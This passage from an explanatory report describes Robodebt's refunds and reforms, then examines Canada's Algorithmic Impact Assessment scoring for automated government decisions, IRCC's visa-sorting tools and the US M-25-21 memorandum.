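Those findings show limits to what any method of describing systems could have achieved. A form with a line for "how annual income becomes fortnightly income" would have made averaging harder to leave out by accident, but an official willing to mislead colleagues could have filled in the line falsely. The form would have offered more protection if it had had the 2014 legal advice attached and required the signature of a lawyer outside the two departments.

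### Repayment and reform

In 2020 the government agreed to refund the roughly A$751 million it had collected from 381,000 people and to cancel the unpaid debts. Recipients received a further A$112 million in 2022 from a class action settlement. Their lawyers reopened that settlement after the royal commission, and on 23 June 2026 Beach approved another A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. The new settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone pursued under the scheme. Beach replaced the 2021 settlement orders but left Murphy's declaration on averaging in place.

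About 125,000 people have registered for a share, according to SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*. They will receive about A$3,500 each on average, after the company that financed the case takes its A$35 million. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, the fixed payments are expected to end in March 2027. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

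The scheme was meant to save money, but SBS puts its total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The original demands and the two settlements add up to about that much, so the figure seems to include roughly A$1 billion in cancelled debts that the government had never collected. Excluding those debts leaves about A$1.4 billion in refunds and settlements.

Several of the royal commission's recommendations address these faults. Proposals to Cabinet should include any legal advice on whether they need legislation. Agencies that automate decisions should publish their business rules so that independent experts can examine them, and should give people a clear way to seek review. Frontline staff should have a proper route for reporting problems. The commission also asked the government to consider giving a body the power to audit automated decision-making, including its fairness and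 ease of use.

The government accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle. The anti-corruption agency reports that the changes to the budget process and to dealings with the Ombudsman are now in place. Progress on automation is less clear. In *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (March 2026), independent member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation of automated government decisions. Canada already has one form of such regulation, a scored questionnaire that departments complete before they automate a decision.

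## Canada's scored questionnaire for automated decisions

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management rules for other federal departments, launched its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in 2019. The directive requires departments to complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a long questionnaire about a planned system. An online form adds up the points, and the total determines whether a person has to make the final decision. Under MITRE's protocol, by contrast, an interviewer finds out where people take part in a workflow and records the answer.

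### Who has to answer, and when

The directive covers any system that makes or supports an *administrative decision*, meaning one that affects somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to grant a work permit. This includes systems that use hand-written rules instead of AI, and tools that only give an officer a score or a summary. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to about 97 institutions. They must comply for systems they developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and for older ones that they significantly change.

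Plain calculations and straightforward legal tests, such as a minimum age, are exempt. Officials could have presented Robodebt's averaging as a calculation, but it replaced an officer's judgement about evidence and so should have been covered.

The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, a senior civil servant, is normally responsible for the assessment. Staff complete it at the start of design and again before the system goes into use, to check that their answers match what they built. They must publish the second version in English and French on the government's open-data website before launch. They then review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

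### Turning answers into a level

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a guide last updated in May 2026, divides 65 questions about risk into six areas. The examples below come from the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), which contains the wording prepared for that year's update.

| Area | Examples of what officials must state | Questions | Maximum points |
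|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Whether the subject attracts intense public scrutiny or frequent lawsuits | 10 | 22 |
| System | Who developed it, and whether staff could manage without it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether it follows written rules or patterns found in data | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | Which kind of service it concerns | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on people's rights, health and income, and whether they are reversible | 20 | 52 |
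| Data | Whether the data are personal, where they come from and whether they represent the clients | 16 | 55 |
| Total | | 65 | 169 |

The total from these areas is the *raw impact score*. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, produce a *mitigation score* for consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points gets 15% off its raw score:

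current score = raw impact score × 0.85, if mitigation score ÷ 77 is at least 0.8

current score = raw impact score, otherwise

The current score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. Level I is up to 25%, Level II is 26% to 50%, Level III is 51% to 75%, and Level IV is above 75%.

In November 2025, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) published an assessment of software that approves routine study-permit extensions. Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025) gives the software's raw score as 58 and its mitigation score as 69. IRCC had earned 90% of the mitigation points, which reduced the raw score by 15% to 49.3. That is 29% of the maximum of 169, which is Level II. Without the deduction, the score would have been 34%, also Level II.

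The deduction can matter more for a riskier system. A raw score of 95 is 56% of the maximum, which is Level III, but the deduction lowers it to 48%, which is Level II. Any raw score between about 86 and 99 drops from Level III to Level II in the same way.

MITRE's risk matrix combines the severity and likelihood of one harm at a time. The Canadian score adds up answers on many subjects, with no separate estimate of likelihood, so mild answers in some areas can mask a grave one in another. A system that earned every possible point for project, decision and impact but none for system, algorithm or data would score 82, or 49%, and land in Level II. A system with the reverse results, harmless to everybody but built on the most troublesome data and software, would score 87, or 51%, and land in Level III. No real system would look like either of these, but they show that much of the score has little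 to do with harm to people.

Officials who don't know the answer to a question are supposed to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But on the risk questions, it can make a system look safer when the department knows little about it.

### Where the score puts a person

The table gives the main requirements at each level, from the directive's 2023 text.

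| Level | Final decision | Peer review | Notice to the public | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Software may make it | None | None | None |
| II | Software may make it | At least one expert | Plain-language notice | None |
| III | A person must make it | At least one expert | Notice and published documentation | The department's most senior official |
| IV | A person must make it | At least two experts | Notice and published documentation | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

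From Level II upwards, a client refused a benefit or service must also receive an explanation of the system's part in the decision. The secretariat amended the directive in June 2025, mainly to strengthen transparency, senior officials' accountability, testing and monitoring. Its current guidance still ties the extent of human involvement to the impact level.

The line between Levels II and III therefore matters most. At Level III, the process must also include specific points where a person can intervene, and staff must take training courses. But the table of requirements sets no minimum time for an officer to examine a file and does not specify what evidence she must see beyond the software's output. Too little time and too little independent evidence both contributed to the Patriot crew's failure.

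The rule is also circular, because the score that determines whether an officer is required depends partly on whether officials say the software will make the decision or only assist an officer. In one IRCC assessment, assisting an officer added two points, and full automation presumably adds more. A department that plans to keep an officer can therefore end up at Level II, where the directive doesn't require one. If it later removed the officer, it would have to redo the assessment, but the new score might still be too low to require one.

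A Level II rating does not determine whether an officer must decide each application. IRCC's visitor-visa software and its temporary scheme for Ukrainians fleeing the war both received that rating. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* explains that an officer makes the final decision on every visitor visa the software handles, while the system for Ukrainians could approve some applications with no officer involved. IRCC itself chose to have an officer decide the visitor visas.

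### Sorting visitor visas

IRCC began using analytics in 2018 to sort online visitor-visa applications from China and India. In January 2022 it updated those two models and added a third for the rest of the world, according to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026). The workflow has a fork near the start:

| Step | Routine application | Any other application |
|---|---|---|
| Sort by complexity | Software | Software |
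| Decide whether the applicant meets the visa's requirements (eligibility) | Software, which can only approve | Officer |
| Check for crime and security concerns (admissibility) | Officer | Officer |
| Grant or refuse the visa | Officer | Officer |

A routine application might come from someone Canada approved to visit within the past ten years. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports that the software lets staff assess eligibility 87% faster for such files. The department also sends some of these files to officers for full review to check the software's approvals.

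IRCC published the assessment in January 2022, with a rating of Level II. According to IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022), the National Research Council wrote the attached peer review in 2018, before the directive existed, and the review doesn't cover everything the directive requires. It is also very unlikely to cover the third model.

A related assessment, IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), covers two tools that sort work permit applications from people already in Canada. The tools use only hand-written rules, and they too can approve eligibility but not refuse it. Their raw score was 52, or 41% of the 126-point maximum that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat set for an older version of the questionnaire. This put them at Level II. The department earned 35 of the 46 mitigation points then available, just short of the 80% needed for the deduction.

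Of those 52 points, 22 were for data. The tools use personal information, draw on several sources and connect to other computer systems, and each of these added four points. Five questions about the effects on people's rights, equality, health and economic interests, and on the environment, added only one point each, because IRCC answered "little to no impact" to all of them. Its reason was that the tools can't refuse anybody. But the questions were about the decision, not the tools, and IRCC itself stated that the stakes of the decisions were very high. A decision on a work permit determines whether somebody can legally earn a living in Canada.

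The department also scored zero on whether the algorithm was a trade secret, although it keeps the rules from the public to protect the immigration system. Both answers may be correct, since a government rule isn't a commercial secret, but applicants still can't examine the rules.

An officer who receives a file the software didn't approve may start out suspicious of it, a risk that is visible in the workflow's fork but not in the score. IRCC trains officers not to let the sorting influence them, and the manual for the work-permit tools states that the groups don't indicate an applicant's risk. For study permits, IRCC doesn't tell officers the software's rules or show them its analysis. But the quality checks it describes for the work-permit tools compare the software's approvals with officers' own, so they examine only the routine branch. To find out whether sorting leads to unjust refusals,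 the department could hide the sorting result from officers for a random sample of the other files and see whether they refuse a smaller share of those than of the rest.

### Who checks the answers

Most of the questionnaire's weaknesses arise because departments score themselves. They also choose their own peer reviewers, who at Level II may be other federal employees. Peer review can still be a useful check. IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* describes a review by data scientists at Canada's foreign ministry, whose job included validating IRCC's answers. Level I systems don't require peer review. A machine-learning tool for employment insurance scored 30 points, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, so it needed neither a peer review nor a public notice. If officials had scored it too low,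 the directive would not have required an outside reviewer to check their answers.

Much of the public evidence on compliance also comes from departments. IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023), a reply to a question in Parliament, said that nobody had found the department in breach of the directive and that it had received a perfect score on the subject in the government's review of departmental management. The department had published seven assessments, more than any other, but all were at Level II, so the ratings are little help in deciding which system to examine first.

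A public list of the government's AI systems could help outsiders spot any that departments had not assessed. The Government of Canada had published a first version of one by late November 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The register's compilers drew partly on the assessments, so the register could also omit systems that nobody had assessed.

Some important systems are out of scope. The armed forces are exempt because they are not legally a department, though the Department of National Defence is covered. The tax agency is exempt under its founding law, and a separate policy exempts national security systems. Systems built before the rule existed are also exempt. IRCC's electronic travel authorisation software has no assessment for this reason, although it approves some travellers with no officer involved, which makes it one of the department's most fully automated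 systems.

On national security, the government replies that departments should follow as much of the directive as they safely can, and that they can sometimes publish an assessment even then because the questionnaire avoids sensitive details. On immigration, IRCC repeated in a February 2026 note that its tools neither refuse applications nor recommend refusal. The secretariat's officials call the questionnaire a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024). In 2025 they added more detailed questions about algorithms and impacts, and more space for departments to explain their answers.

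*AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a submission from the advocacy group AIGS Canada, calls for larger changes, including continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight and mandatory safety cases for advanced AI, with safeguards comparable to those in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case would at least require a department to connect its answers in an argument. Departments now describe the system's role in a text box and answer the scored questions by subject, so points for poor data don't show which step uses the data or who could catch a mistake there.

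One question in the 2025 wording follows the workflow. Departments must say whether they have linked every key decision point in the system's logic to the relevant law, policy or procedure. Anyone answering it honestly for Robodebt would have had to find the legal authority for averaging. But it is a yes-or-no question among 41 on mitigation, and a department could answer "no" and still qualify for the 15% deduction.

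### The American alternative

Agencies in the United States apply a definition instead of calculating a score. Under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety. An agency must then follow a fixed list of practices, including testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, training, human oversight and a way to appeal. One serious effect triggers the whole list, however mild the system's other effects are. The phrase "principal basis" is a weak point, because an agency with software like Canada's visa triage could argue that the officer's judgement is the principal basis and the software only assists. The Canadian directive covers systems that assist officers as well as those that make decisions. The memorandum also excludes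 national security systems, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual practices. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they followed the list, and were to stop using any high-impact system that fell short without a waiver.
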